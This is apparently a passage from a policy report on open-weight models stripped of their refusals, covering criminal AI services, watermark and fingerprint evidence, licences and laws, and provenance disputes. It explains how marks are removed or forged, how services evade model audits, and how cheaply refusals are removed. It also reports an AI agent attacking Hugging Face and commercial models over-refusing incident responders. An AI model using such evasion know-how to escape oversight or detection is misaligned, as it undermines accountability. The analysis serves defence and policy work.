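Lin and colleagues identified the model behind 205 of the 212. Only three of those, about 1.5 per cent, ran on a model that anyone could download. One was FreedomGPT, a service based on an uncensored version of Llama 2, and the others were two FlowGPT projects based on Pygmalion-13B. Most of the rest relied on jailbreaking commercial models, especially OpenAI's. Lin and colleagues write that sellers often used "uncensored" models, but they include two older OpenAI models that were never open-weight.

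The share could be somewhat higher among the seven services whose model the researchers couldn't identify. One was WormGPT, whose sellers claimed to use GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model. The researchers paid for access but never received it.

The evidence since 2023 doesn't show sellers generally moving to open-weight models, although they had a good reason to. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working in January 2024, when OpenAI retired the models they depended on, and nobody can retire a downloaded copy. ThreatDown examined several criminal storefronts in June 2026 and found that most of what they sell is a jailbroken commercial model, resold access to one, or a scam that delivers nothing. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* also concludes that criminals still mostly jailbreak commercial models.

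The 2025 study by Lin and colleagues has higher numbers, but they searched for web applications that advertised uncensored text, which would naturally turn up many uncensored models. They found 188 candidates and could identify the models behind 65. Of these 65, 52 used at least one downloadable model without working safeguards, and most of the 52 also offered ordinary or closed models. On three underground forums, they found only 32 listings that involved uncensored models.

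I would not read the low share in underground markets as evidence that few criminals use stripped models.

Most people who buy such a service can't or won't run a model themselves. ThreatDown compares GhostGPT, at $50 a week, with a free model that runs offline and leaves no record with any provider. Counts of services don't include criminals who choose the free model.

Tamper evidence could help identify the models behind the services that do exist. Lin and colleagues read settings pages, followed users' discussions and watched network traffic, but still could not identify the models in 123 of the 188 applications. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, had renamed two Dolphin models "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". The researchers learned what they were from the service's chat server. If the original models had carried a fingerprint, the researchers might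 have identified them by asking the service a few questions.

### Which misuse leaves something to examine

Counting the users of stripped models would not be enough to show whether tamper evidence deters misuse, because only some kinds of misuse produce output that other people see.

| Kind of misuse | What other people see |
|---|---|
| Phishing and scam messages | The message |
| Sexual images of real people | The image, if the maker shares it |
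| Propaganda | The posts |
| Malware | The program, once someone deploys it |
| Planning an attack | Nothing from the model |
| Translating documents for one's own use | Nothing |
| Researching a target | Nothing |
| Searching software for flaws | Nothing, until someone exploits a flaw |
| Sexual role-play with a chatbot | Nothing |

Some outputs that people see are too short for an examiner to use. The phishing emails that WolfGPT wrote for Lin and colleagues averaged 67 words, and those from the other services averaged 196. The text-only lineage test described earlier needs a few hundred tokens, so an examiner would often have to pool several emails and be confident that they came from the same sender. Getting enough text is easier with propaganda, because an account that posts every day soon produces it.

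Malware is harder to trace to a model, because compiling source code discards much of the original text, including any watermark in the wording. According to ThreatDown, though, the newest kinds of AI-driven malware run a model on the victim's own computer to avoid contacting a provider. If the attacker supplied the model, investigators may be able to recover its weights, which is more evidence than they get from almost any other crime on the list.

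The search for software flaws falls between the two groups, because the search is private but an exploit has to touch somebody else's system to do damage. In May 2026 Google's threat researchers identified what they believed was the first exploit that criminals had developed with AI for a previously unknown flaw, and they had the attackers' script to study. A script like that may show that an AI helped without showing which model it was or whether anyone had stripped it.

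Planning usually comes to light only when people talk about it. Michigan Public mentions a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack. No mark in a model helped bring this claim to light.

Lin and colleagues sorted their 11,598 models by the purposes that publishers advertised. They counted 3,446 for sexual role-play and 413 for offensive cybersecurity, though a model can have several purposes. Much of the role-play is probably legal, but the counts suggest that a large part of everyday use is private conversation, which no detector will ever pick up.

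### Measuring the part nobody sees

A useful study would take a random sample of people or computers and find out how many run a stripped model and what for. No published study seems to have done this. Several approaches are possible, but each has a serious weakness.

The easiest improvement would be for Hugging Face to publish how many different accounts and internet addresses download each stripped model. That would replace the 22 million figure with something closer to a number of people. It would still miss copies from other sites and wouldn't show what anyone did with the file.

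A survey could ask people directly, but few will admit to a crime. Survey researchers have a method for this called randomised response. Each person secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the overall share still gives an estimate:

p = 2y − 1

Here y is the share of people who say "yes" and p is the share for whom the true answer is "yes". If 50.5 per cent say "yes", the estimate is 1 per cent. Because the coin adds noise, the standard error of p with 10,000 people is also about 1 percentage point, so a true rate of 1 per cent would be hard to tell from zero. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point takes about a million people. Fraud with stripped models might be common enough in some groups to measure this way, but planning a biological attack is certainly too rare.

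Software such as Ollama could also report which models people run. But the most careful users, who are the most important to measure, would turn the reporting off or switch to a program without it.

Police forces have the best material because they already seize computers in fraud, abuse and terrorism cases. They could record whether each computer holds a stripped model, whether the owner used it for the offence, and whether anything it produced had reached other people. A few hundred such records would show, for the first time, how often a stripped model is involved in a crime and how often its outputs could have revealed it. But they would cover only people the police had caught. Offenders whose outputs are visible are probably easier to catch, so the records would overstate how visible misuse is.

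## Whether the evidence survives deliberate removal

Watermarks and planted fingerprints can identify a model only if its developer put one in and it is still there. Few developers seem to use them. Casper and colleagues found no mention of tracing techniques in the documentation of 2025's most downloaded model families or of the image and video models that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. They suggest three possible reasons: developers don't use these techniques, they use them without saying so, or the techniques aren't good enough yet.

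There is little sign that this changed in 2026. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November, calls such techniques "emerging" and names no release that uses one. Its description of GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August, covers staged access and safety evaluations but doesn't mention a mark.

According to JD Supra's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released*, an early draft of the EU's code suggested that developers of open-weight models should encode marks in the weights during training. The final version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), only encourages developers to build watermarking into their models, and it defines "encouraged" measures as voluntary. The legal duty to mark outputs falls on companies that provide AI systems, such as chatbots. A developer that publishes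 only weights can choose whether to sign the code.

### Robust and fragile marks

A robust mark survives changes, so it can identify the source of something altered, while a fragile mark breaks when anyone makes a change, so it can reveal the change. One mark cannot easily do both. A robust fingerprint would be present in both stripped and untouched copies of Llama, so it would not show which had been altered. A fragile fingerprint would be missing from the stripped copy, but also from every model that never had one, so its absence would not show that the copy came from Llama.

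Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, get round this for text with a method called Cocktail, which puts a robust and a fragile mark into the same passage. The standard watermark favours one set of words at each step, while Cocktail draws 30 sets and divides them between the two marks. The robust mark's sets depend only on the previous token, so changing one word disturbs the mark only around that word. The fragile mark's sets depend on all the text so far, so the same change scrambles that mark from there to the end.

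The detector gives each mark a score:

z = (hits − n/2) / √(n/4)

Each set contains about half the vocabulary. A hit is a case where the token in the text belongs to one of the favoured sets, and n is the number of tokens times the number of sets. If a passage has 300 tokens and each mark has 15 sets, n is 4,500. Unmarked text would get about 2,250 hits by chance, and a passage with 2,350 hits would score about 3. The detector compares the two scores with thresholds and gives one of three results:

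| Robust mark | Fragile mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Intact |
| Present | Missing | Tampered |
| Missing | Ignored | No watermark |

Feng and colleagues tested Cocktail on text from two small models, with one and four billion parameters. They replaced some of the words or reversed the sentiment, for instance turning praise into criticism. Cocktail flagged between 89.5 and 100 per cent of the altered texts, depending on the settings, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the intact ones. Four earlier watermarks, each with a single robust signal, flagged at most 23.1 per cent of the altered texts. Cocktail is weaker at detecting changes near the end of a passage, because they leave most of the fragile mark in place.

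Cocktail detects changes to text, not to weights. If someone ran a model stripped of its refusals with Cocktail switched on and asked for a phishing email, the detector would classify the email as intact, because nobody edited it after the model generated it. To reveal the stripping, a fragile mark would have to be in the weights, survive harmless changes such as compression, and break when someone removed the refusals. It would also need a robust mark beside it. If a user removed both marks, the detector would return "no watermark", as it does for text written by a person.

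### How much evidence a modified model leaves

The watermark by Bakshi and colleagues is in the weights, so later changes to the weights can weaken the evidence that their detector finds in a text. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2027), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, proved a limit on how far a modification can shift this evidence:

change in average evidence per token ≤ (spread of the mark's effect) × tanh(spread of the modification's effect ÷ 4)

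A model scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing one. The watermark raises some scores relative to others, and so does any later modification. The spread is the difference between the largest and smallest rise in score. The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large.

A small modification can therefore remove only a limited amount of evidence. The gentlest change in the experiments had an average spread of about 1.1. At a point in the text with that spread, the evidence can move by at most 26 per cent of the watermark's own spread. The heaviest change had an average spread of about 10.4, which raises the limit to 99 per cent and leaves almost no protection.

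The formula covers the worst case, and most modifications are far from it. A modification's effect on the watermark depends on whether it pushes the model away from the words that the watermark favours. Shekhar and colleagues calculated that the most damaging modification would need an average spread of only about 0.4 to halve the expected evidence at a given point in a text. The light changes they tested had spreads about 3 to 18 times as large but did little harm, because they weren't aimed at the watermark. The calculation doesn't show that a small modification could remove the watermark from a whole passage, because it applies to one point at a time and the same change to the weights has different effects at different points.

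They measured how often the detector recognised passages of 64 tokens from two marked models:

| State of the marked model | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.8% | 85.4% |
| After either of two light changes | 90.8–94.8% | 85.6–86.0% |
| After a heavier modification | 28.8% | 11.6% |

The heavier modification was an ordinary one, not designed to attack the watermark. None of the changes removed a model's refusals, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing that would count as a light or heavy modification. Some of the watermark survived the heavier modification, because the modified models' passages still tended to score higher than unmarked ones. A lower threshold would therefore catch more of them but also cause more false alarms.

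Shekhar and colleagues also tried to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the share of passages the detector would miss. The limit was 100 per cent in every case, including for the unmodified models, so it provides no useful guarantee.

Bakshi and colleagues had reported that their watermark withstands later changes better than earlier methods do. That may well be true even if their watermark holds up poorly, because the earlier methods could be worse. *SAME* (2026) presents a newer watermark based on the meaning of text, and its designers report that it is highly resistant to removal. It may be an improvement, but designers' own tests tend to make their work look better than it is. Casper and colleagues describe this pattern in tamper-resistant safeguards, which often last much longer in their designers' tests than in tests by outsiders. They also note that there is no standard test of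 how long watermarks last.

Lineage tests don't depend on a planted mark, but they can fail too. According to Casper and colleagues, most are designed for models with a single parent, and handling deliberate attempts to hide a model's origin is still an open problem.

Other designers mark only harmful outputs, as Paladin does with phishing emails. In *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs*, Aremu, Baser and colleagues (2026) found that detectors recognise such marks almost perfectly at first, but catch little or nothing once a user tries to remove them.

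### False alarms

Even a mark that nobody has tried to remove can be a poor basis for accusing people. Suppose that a platform screens 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 come from a marked model. Its detector recognises 90 per cent of marked messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag 900 marked messages and 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 8 per cent of its flags are right. In general:

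share of flags that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of messages that come from the marked model, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | About 8% |
| 25% | 1% | 250 | 9,990 | About 2% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 900 | About 100 | About 90% |

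After the heavier modification, the detection rate for Llama was roughly 25 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help the platform much more than improving detection, but very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. Shekhar and colleagues saw no false alarms in 500 unmarked passages for each model, but the true rate could still be nearly 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000 wrong flags in the example. Their unmarked passages all came from the original models, so the result also doesn't show how often the detector would flag human writing.

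Combining several messages from one account can reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three innocent messages all being flagged would be one in a million, while three marked messages would all be flagged 73 per cent of the time. But one person's messages resemble each other, so a writer whose style triggers one false alarm may well trigger another.

The same detector works much better on a small group of suspicious messages. If an investigator has 20 messages and half of them come from the marked model, the detector will flag about nine of the ten marked messages, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10 per cent. A mark is therefore more useful for following up a suspicion than for finding suspects among the general public.

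### Forged marks and wrongful accusation

Feng and colleagues designed Cocktail to counter an attack in which someone changes a few important words in marked text. A robust mark survives the edit, so the detector attributes the altered statement to a model that never produced it. A forger can also study many outputs to learn which words a watermark favours, then add the mark to other text. Feng and colleagues explain that this is easier when the favoured words depend on only a short stretch of text, which also makes a mark robust. A mark that is hard to remove may therefore be easier to forge. Cocktail's fragile mark is harder to imitate, so its detector should flag most forgeries as tampered.

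With an open-weight model, someone can frame another user without forging the mark. Suppose a company uses a marked model for customer service. A rival who wants to embarrass the company can download the same model, generate an offensive message and publish it under the company's name. The detector will correctly identify the model that produced the message, and the company will look guilty.

An accused person may also struggle to challenge the result. Bakshi and colleagues' method requires the unmarked original model, which the developer keeps private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The European Commission's code lets companies limit detectors for ordinary text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can be misleading. It also requires companies to supply a digitally signed copy of a detection result on request. This copy shows which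 text the company tested, but it doesn't let the accused check whether the detector was right.

Wrongful accusations harm innocent people and weaken deterrence. A penalty deters misuse only if misuse makes the penalty more likely. The detector in the example has a 90 per cent chance of flagging a marked message and a 1 per cent chance of flagging an innocent one. If a misuser removes the mark, their messages are flagged about as rarely as everyone else's, so holding back no longer reduces their risk of being penalised.

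### Whom a mark still catches

Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledges that its watermark, SynthID, "isn't built to directly stop motivated adversaries". A mark can still catch people, but only those who are careless or don't know it is there. Someone who downloads a marked model and makes only light changes, such as compressing it to fit on a laptop, will probably leave the mark readable.

A mark can't deter people who don't know about it, but announcing it, as with Paladin's tag, also alerts people who can remove it. The mark may therefore deter only users who know about it but lack the skill or patience to remove it, and even they may download a copy from someone who has already done so.

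## Whether stripping a model breaks a rule

A mark that survives an attempt to remove it can still fail as a deterrent, because the person it exposes may have broken no rule. Most leading open-weight models have licences that let users modify them however they like. Some laws impose duties on people who modify AI systems, but these mainly protect the labels on AI-generated content rather than the model's refusals.

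### What the licences allow

Licences can change from one release to the next, so the comparison below names specific releases.

| Release | Licence | Does it let users remove the safeguards? | What the developer can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 (Z.AI) | MIT | Yes | Claim copyright infringement if someone drops the licence notice |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | MIT with one extra condition | Yes, but very large commercial services must display the model's name | Claim copyright infringement |
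| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | Yes, but anyone who passes on changed files must say so | Claim copyright infringement |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0, with a short policy requiring users to obey the law | Yes, on the same condition | Claim copyright infringement |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Google's own terms | Not to produce content that Google prohibits | End the licence and require the user to delete the model |
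| Llama 4 (Meta) | Meta's own terms | No | End the licence and require the user to delete the model |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences that predate the current generation of AI and contain no terms about safeguards. Someone who removes the refusals from Qwen3 at home therefore does not breach Alibaba's licence, and even a perfect lineage test would only show that they used the model as the licence allows.

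Of the four permissive licences, Apache comes closest to a rule on tampering, with its condition about changed files. A seller who passes off a stripped Qwen3 as the original breaks that condition, and a comparison with the published file would expose them. A publisher who puts "abliterated" in the model's name has probably already met it. The condition doesn't apply to people who keep the modified model to themselves.

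Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids users from intentionally removing safety measures. Google's policy for Gemma 3 forbids attempts to bypass safety filters, but it is less clear whether the policy also forbids removing refusals for a purpose that Google allows. Google released Gemma 4 in 2026 under Apache 2.0, which permits removing refusals. A fingerprint that identifies a model only as "Gemma" would therefore not show whether the user had broken a rule.

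A user can break a model's terms without stripping its safeguards. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that models will give medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' terms say not to use them for professional advice. A user can also strip a model and then use it only for things the terms allow, such as writing a violent novel.

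### Whether a developer could enforce its terms

Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, doubt that developers could enforce even clear use restrictions in US courts. Their argument starts with copyright. A copyright owner can attach conditions to a licence because copying the work without permission is unlawful. But a court could decide that model weights are purely functional and so not protected by copyright. Nobody would then need permission to copy them, and the licence conditions would lose their force.

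The developer might still have a contract with the user. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and US courts disagree about whether it can forbid copying that copyright law allows. Some hold that federal copyright law overrides such a term, a doctrine called preemption. Henderson and Lemley expect laws against hacking and breaking digital locks to give developers little help.

Suppose Anna downloads Llama 4 from Meta, accepts the terms, removes the refusals and uploads the result without the terms. Ben downloads her version. If Meta owns a copyright in the weights, Ben needs a licence to copy them, so Meta has a claim against him even though he never dealt with Meta. If it doesn't, Meta has no claim against him, and only Anna has broken an agreement. Meta's terms let it end her licence, but she may never have needed one. Meta could also sue her for breach of contract, but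 it would probably struggle to show a financial loss because it gives the model away.

Ben's position is common. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, use restrictions often get lost when people modify a model and upload it again.

Developers have not tested any of this in court. Henderson and Lemley found that some had suspended accounts over misuse, but none had sued for money or a court order. They think developers had ideal opportunities to sue. The licence for the image model Stable Diffusion 2 forbids using it to harass people, and many people have used Stable Diffusion models to make sexual images of others without consent. Cost can't fully explain the lack of lawsuits, since some developers are among the largest companies in the world. The case that did reach court came from the San Francisco City Attorney, who sued the operators of websites that misused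 open models.

Some researchers still defend licences that restrict how people use a model. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), Danish Contractor and colleagues argued that ethical guidelines for AI are hard to enforce, whereas a licence can turn the same principles into legal conditions. These licences usually require anyone who shares the model or a modified version to pass on the restrictions. If everyone complied, Ben would have received the terms along with Anna's file.

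A defender can also use some of Henderson and Lemley's own points. They complain that US courts have been far too quick to enforce terms that a company merely posts on a web page, which suggests that a developer might win. They also think that a small share of "responsible use" terms could be made more enforceable, and that terms against competing with the developer are weaker. A licence can also influence people without a lawsuit. A bank's lawyers will probably tell it to follow Meta's terms even if they think Meta might lose in court.

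I find the defence convincing for companies like the bank, but they are unlikely to misuse a stripped model anyway. It is weak for private use, because a licence affects a hobbyist only if they read it, care about it and think someone might enforce it, and the record so far gives them no reason to expect enforcement.

### California's rules on labels

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires providers of generative AI systems to put a hidden label in the images, video and audio their systems make. The label gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. Under the original act, if a provider knew that a licensee had changed a system so that it could no longer add the label, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. The licensee then had to stop using the system. The legislature has since rewritten the part of the act that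 concerns licences.

An amendment, AB 853, delayed the act until 2 August 2026. On 30 September 2026 another amendment, SB 1000, replaced the revocation rule, which had been in force for about eight weeks. According to the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026), the procedure is now as follows:

1. The provider tells licensees about their duties under the act when it licenses the system.
2. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission or to send a notice.
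3. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system and sharing it, including any copies, and must report back.
4. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports doing neither, the provider informs the state's Attorney General.

The option of sending a notice matters for open-weight models because the old rule could have required a developer to revoke rights that it had granted irrevocably under Apache 2.0.

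The word "identifiable" excludes most private use. The duty to stop using the system could in principle apply to someone at home, but only after the provider had found out who they were. Under SB 1000, providers also have no duty to monitor what licensees do. A developer that searches for altered copies of its model may therefore take on duties it would otherwise have avoided, which gives it a small reason not to invest in tamper evidence.

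Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 also widened the act, which used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, to any generative AI system that the public can access in California. Someone who publishes a modified image model might count as a provider, because the definition includes anyone who "otherwise produces" such a system. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and for providers each day counts as a separate violation.

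From 1 January 2027, websites that offer model weights for download must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required labels. From the same date, large social media platforms, file-sharing sites and search engines must check content for standard origin data and show users what they find. These rules would make missing labels easier to notice, but they don't help to identify who made the content. Providers must also offer a free tool for reading the labels, which may not reveal personal information without the person's consent. The act therefore helps to trace content to a model but deliberately limits tracing it to a person.

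None of these duties concerns refusals. An image model complies with the act if it labels its pictures and breaches it if someone has disabled the label, whether or not the model refuses to make propaganda. The labelling duty also doesn't cover text, so it doesn't apply to a stripped chatbot that writes fraudulent emails.

### The European Union's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to 金融界's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other requirements, but not from this one.

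The duty falls on whoever provides the system, so a company that builds a chatbot on a stripped version of Qwen must mark its output, whether or not Alibaba put a watermark in the weights. The voluntary code of practice includes a measure against removing marks, but the law firm Freshfields reports that signatories must watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. WolfGPT's phishing emails were much shorter.

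The AI Act also covers people who modify general-purpose models. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the associated code of practice gives them the duties of a provider once their changes significantly alter a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Stripping could arguably alter the risk. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing power used in the original training, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

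Since 2 December the AI Act has also prohibited using AI to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, whether or not anyone modified the model. The fines for prohibited practices are higher, at up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. However, the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users, so it may not cover someone who makes such images at home. National criminal law may still apply to them.

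### When possessing the model is the offence

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an AI tool designed to create child sexual abuse material. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Possessing the images is a separate, older offence, which also covers realistic computer-generated ones.

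An offence of possession makes tamper evidence more useful against private misuse. Under the licences and labelling laws, a file on a seized laptop shows at most that someone modified a model. If possession is an offence, the file itself can be the evidence of the crime, even if the police find no images. An examiner could show that someone had adapted the model by comparing it with the published original, and could use its training data or behaviour to show what it was adapted for.

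The offence covers only tools made or adapted to create abuse images. A model fine-tuned on such images would qualify, but a general "uncensored" chatbot or an image model whose owner had only switched off a filter probably would not. The police still need a reason to search the computer, so the offence increases the penalty more than the chance of being caught.

| Rule | Covers removing refusals | Covers removing content labels | Reaches private use |
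|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Apache 2.0 licences | No | No | No |
| Llama 4 terms | Yes | Not mainly | On paper |
| California AI Transparency Act | No | Yes, for images, video and audio | Only after a notice to an identified licensee |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | Indirectly, because providers must mark outputs | Hardly |
| UK offence on AI tools for abuse images | Only if the change adapts the tool for that purpose | No | Yes |

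The table omits ordinary criminal law because it doesn't depend on the model. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster used a stripped model, an intact one or none at all. Evidence of tampering may help the police find a suspect, but tampering is not an additional offence under these laws.

### Legitimate uses of models that don't refuse

Rules against stripping are rare partly because many people, including developers, have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that before releasing a model, its developer should try to remove the safeguards and then measure how dangerous the result is. Testing a model only with its refusals in place can underestimate the harm it could do. A developer that follows this advice will have a stripped copy of its own model.

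Security work is the most common example outside the laboratories. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the security team turned to an open-weight model after a commercial one refused to help. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the attacker was an AI agent and that the team used Z.AI's GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 records of the agent's actions. Hugging Face complained that the leading American companies' models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

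Forlini's report on this case doesn't mention any modification, and the team appears to have used GLM 5.2 as Z.AI released it. People sometimes cite the case in favour of models without safeguards, but it shows only that defenders need models that will examine malicious code, and an ordinary open-weight model was enough for that. A defender whose chosen model refused would still have a good reason to strip it. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, drew the wider lesson that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission".

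The attack also shows that a victim may learn little about the model used against it. Hugging Face had thousands of records, a skilled security team and more knowledge of open models than almost any other company, but at the time of the report it still didn't know which model had powered the agent.

People can also remove safeguards without meaning to. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting 3 per cent of a model's weights, a technique for making models smaller, was enough to remove its refusals. A hospital that trains a model on its own records might end up with one that answers almost anything. A refusal test would give the same result for the hospital's model as for one a criminal had stripped on purpose. Meta's terms forbid only intentional removal,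 so Meta would need evidence of the user's intent, which the weights rarely provide.

A law against stripping would have to deal with all of these people. It could exempt them, much as the British government proposed in November 2025 to let authorised testers check whether AI models can produce child abuse images. Such exemptions suit a few known organisations better than independent researchers, who may give up if they have to apply for permission. Henderson and Lemley already worry that developers' terms discourage good-faith research, and they would prefer legislation that separates good uses of AI from bad ones and restricts the bad ones. Under such laws, proof that someone had stripped a model would be a reason to investigate what they did with it, which would usually require other evidence.

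## Companies and sellers of modified models

Exposure is most likely to deter companies, because they can lose customers, partners or their payment provider without breaking any law. Enough cases now exist to see roughly how exposure harms them, but most involve companies that hid where a model came from. Public examples of a company secretly removing a model's safeguards are much harder to find.

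### Checking which model a service runs

Customers of a hosted model see only its answers, so they can't compare files. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to check a service anyway, provided the model it claims to run has public weights:

1. The auditor runs the published weights on 25 prompts, ten times each. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random.
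2. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service, also ten times each.
3. For every two answers to the same prompt, the auditor works out the share of positions at which they have the same character.
4. The auditor averages these shares and calculates a distance:

distance = (match within the reference answers) + (match within the service's answers) − 2 × (match between the two sets)

If the service runs the published model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose the reference answers match each other at 12 per cent of positions, the service's answers match each other at 14 per cent, and the two sets match at only 9 per cent. The distance is then 0.12 + 0.14 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.08. To judge whether that is large, the auditor draws many pairs of samples from the published model alone and checks how often the distance between them is at least 0.08.

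In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, including all four of Perplexity's and some from Amazon, Groq, Fireworks and Replicate. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any change that could alter the answers. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, which had no failures. He declared this, and Together did not see the results before publication.

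A failed test doesn't show why it failed. A company may store the weights at lower precision to save money, or reuse old answers to similar questions, for reasons unrelated to refusals. Still, the test would probably catch a stripped model sold as the original. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 samples, some of them computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time, even on prompts unrelated to code. But they didn't try removing refusals, and some methods for doing that are designed to change ordinary answers as little as possible.

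An operator can avoid the test by not claiming to run any particular model. Muah.AI had renamed its two Dolphin models, so an auditor had no reference to compare them with. It is also unclear whether the 2024 results changed anyone's behaviour, because nobody seems to have published a second audit of the same companies.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't offer them, and 187 research papers that had used these services. They tested eight models at each of three sellers with a tool that sends chosen questions and matches the answers to the closest model in a database. In 11 of the 24 tests, the closest match was not the model the seller had advertised. Two sellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

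Zhang and colleagues checked the tool on six services of their own, three honest and three that ran the wrong model. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of the substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 failures are probably real. Some may not be, because in two cases the tool matched the service to a larger model than the customer had paid for, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and a seller who wants to cut costs has no reason to supply a larger model.

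Reselling access breaks the developers' terms, and selling one model under another's name deceives the customer. But anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17 services, so there is nobody obvious to punish. Four services have closed, but this is weak evidence of deterrence, because two of them closed while the researchers were still measuring, and the researchers had avoided contacting any seller in case it changed the results. Although these sellers have paying customers, their anonymity lets them abandon a damaged reputation.

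### Cursor and Huawei

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched the model Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on Cursor's own benchmark at a much lower price. Cursor's announcement did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer found an internal name referring to Kimi in a response from Cursor's servers and posted it on X, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*.

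Cursor confirmed the model's origin within days. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer next time. The rule most likely to apply was a condition in Kimi's licence that very large commercial services display the model's name. But Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), and said Cursor had used Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

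The exposure seems to have done Cursor little harm beyond embarrassment. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi weights, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) named the base on launch day. The new model ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Exposure made Cursor more open about using Kimi but didn't make it stop, and nobody with a right to object had asked it to. The original exposure relied on a label that Cursor had left in its software and could easily have removed, so nobody needed a fingerprint.

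The accusation against Huawei relied on a fingerprint, the correlation between its Pangu model and Alibaba's Qwen. zhangxinyue (2025) describes further evidence, a copyright notice from Alibaba's Qwen team that remained in Huawei's published code. The accuser used the name HonestAGI and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own chips, The Decoder reports. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code in line with the usual standards. Reusing code could explain the copyright notice without any copying of weights, but it doesn't explain the correlation. The accusation led Huawei to issue a public denial and may have hurt its credibility.

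Both cases concern a model's undisclosed origin. Neither company was accused of removing safeguards, so the cases are only indirect evidence of the consequences of doing so. A bank that secretly ran its customer chatbot on a model with its safeguards removed would probably face angrier customers than Cursor did, and perhaps a regulator. The bank could also deny this more plausibly than Cursor could, because a tester who got harmful answers might have used a jailbreak.

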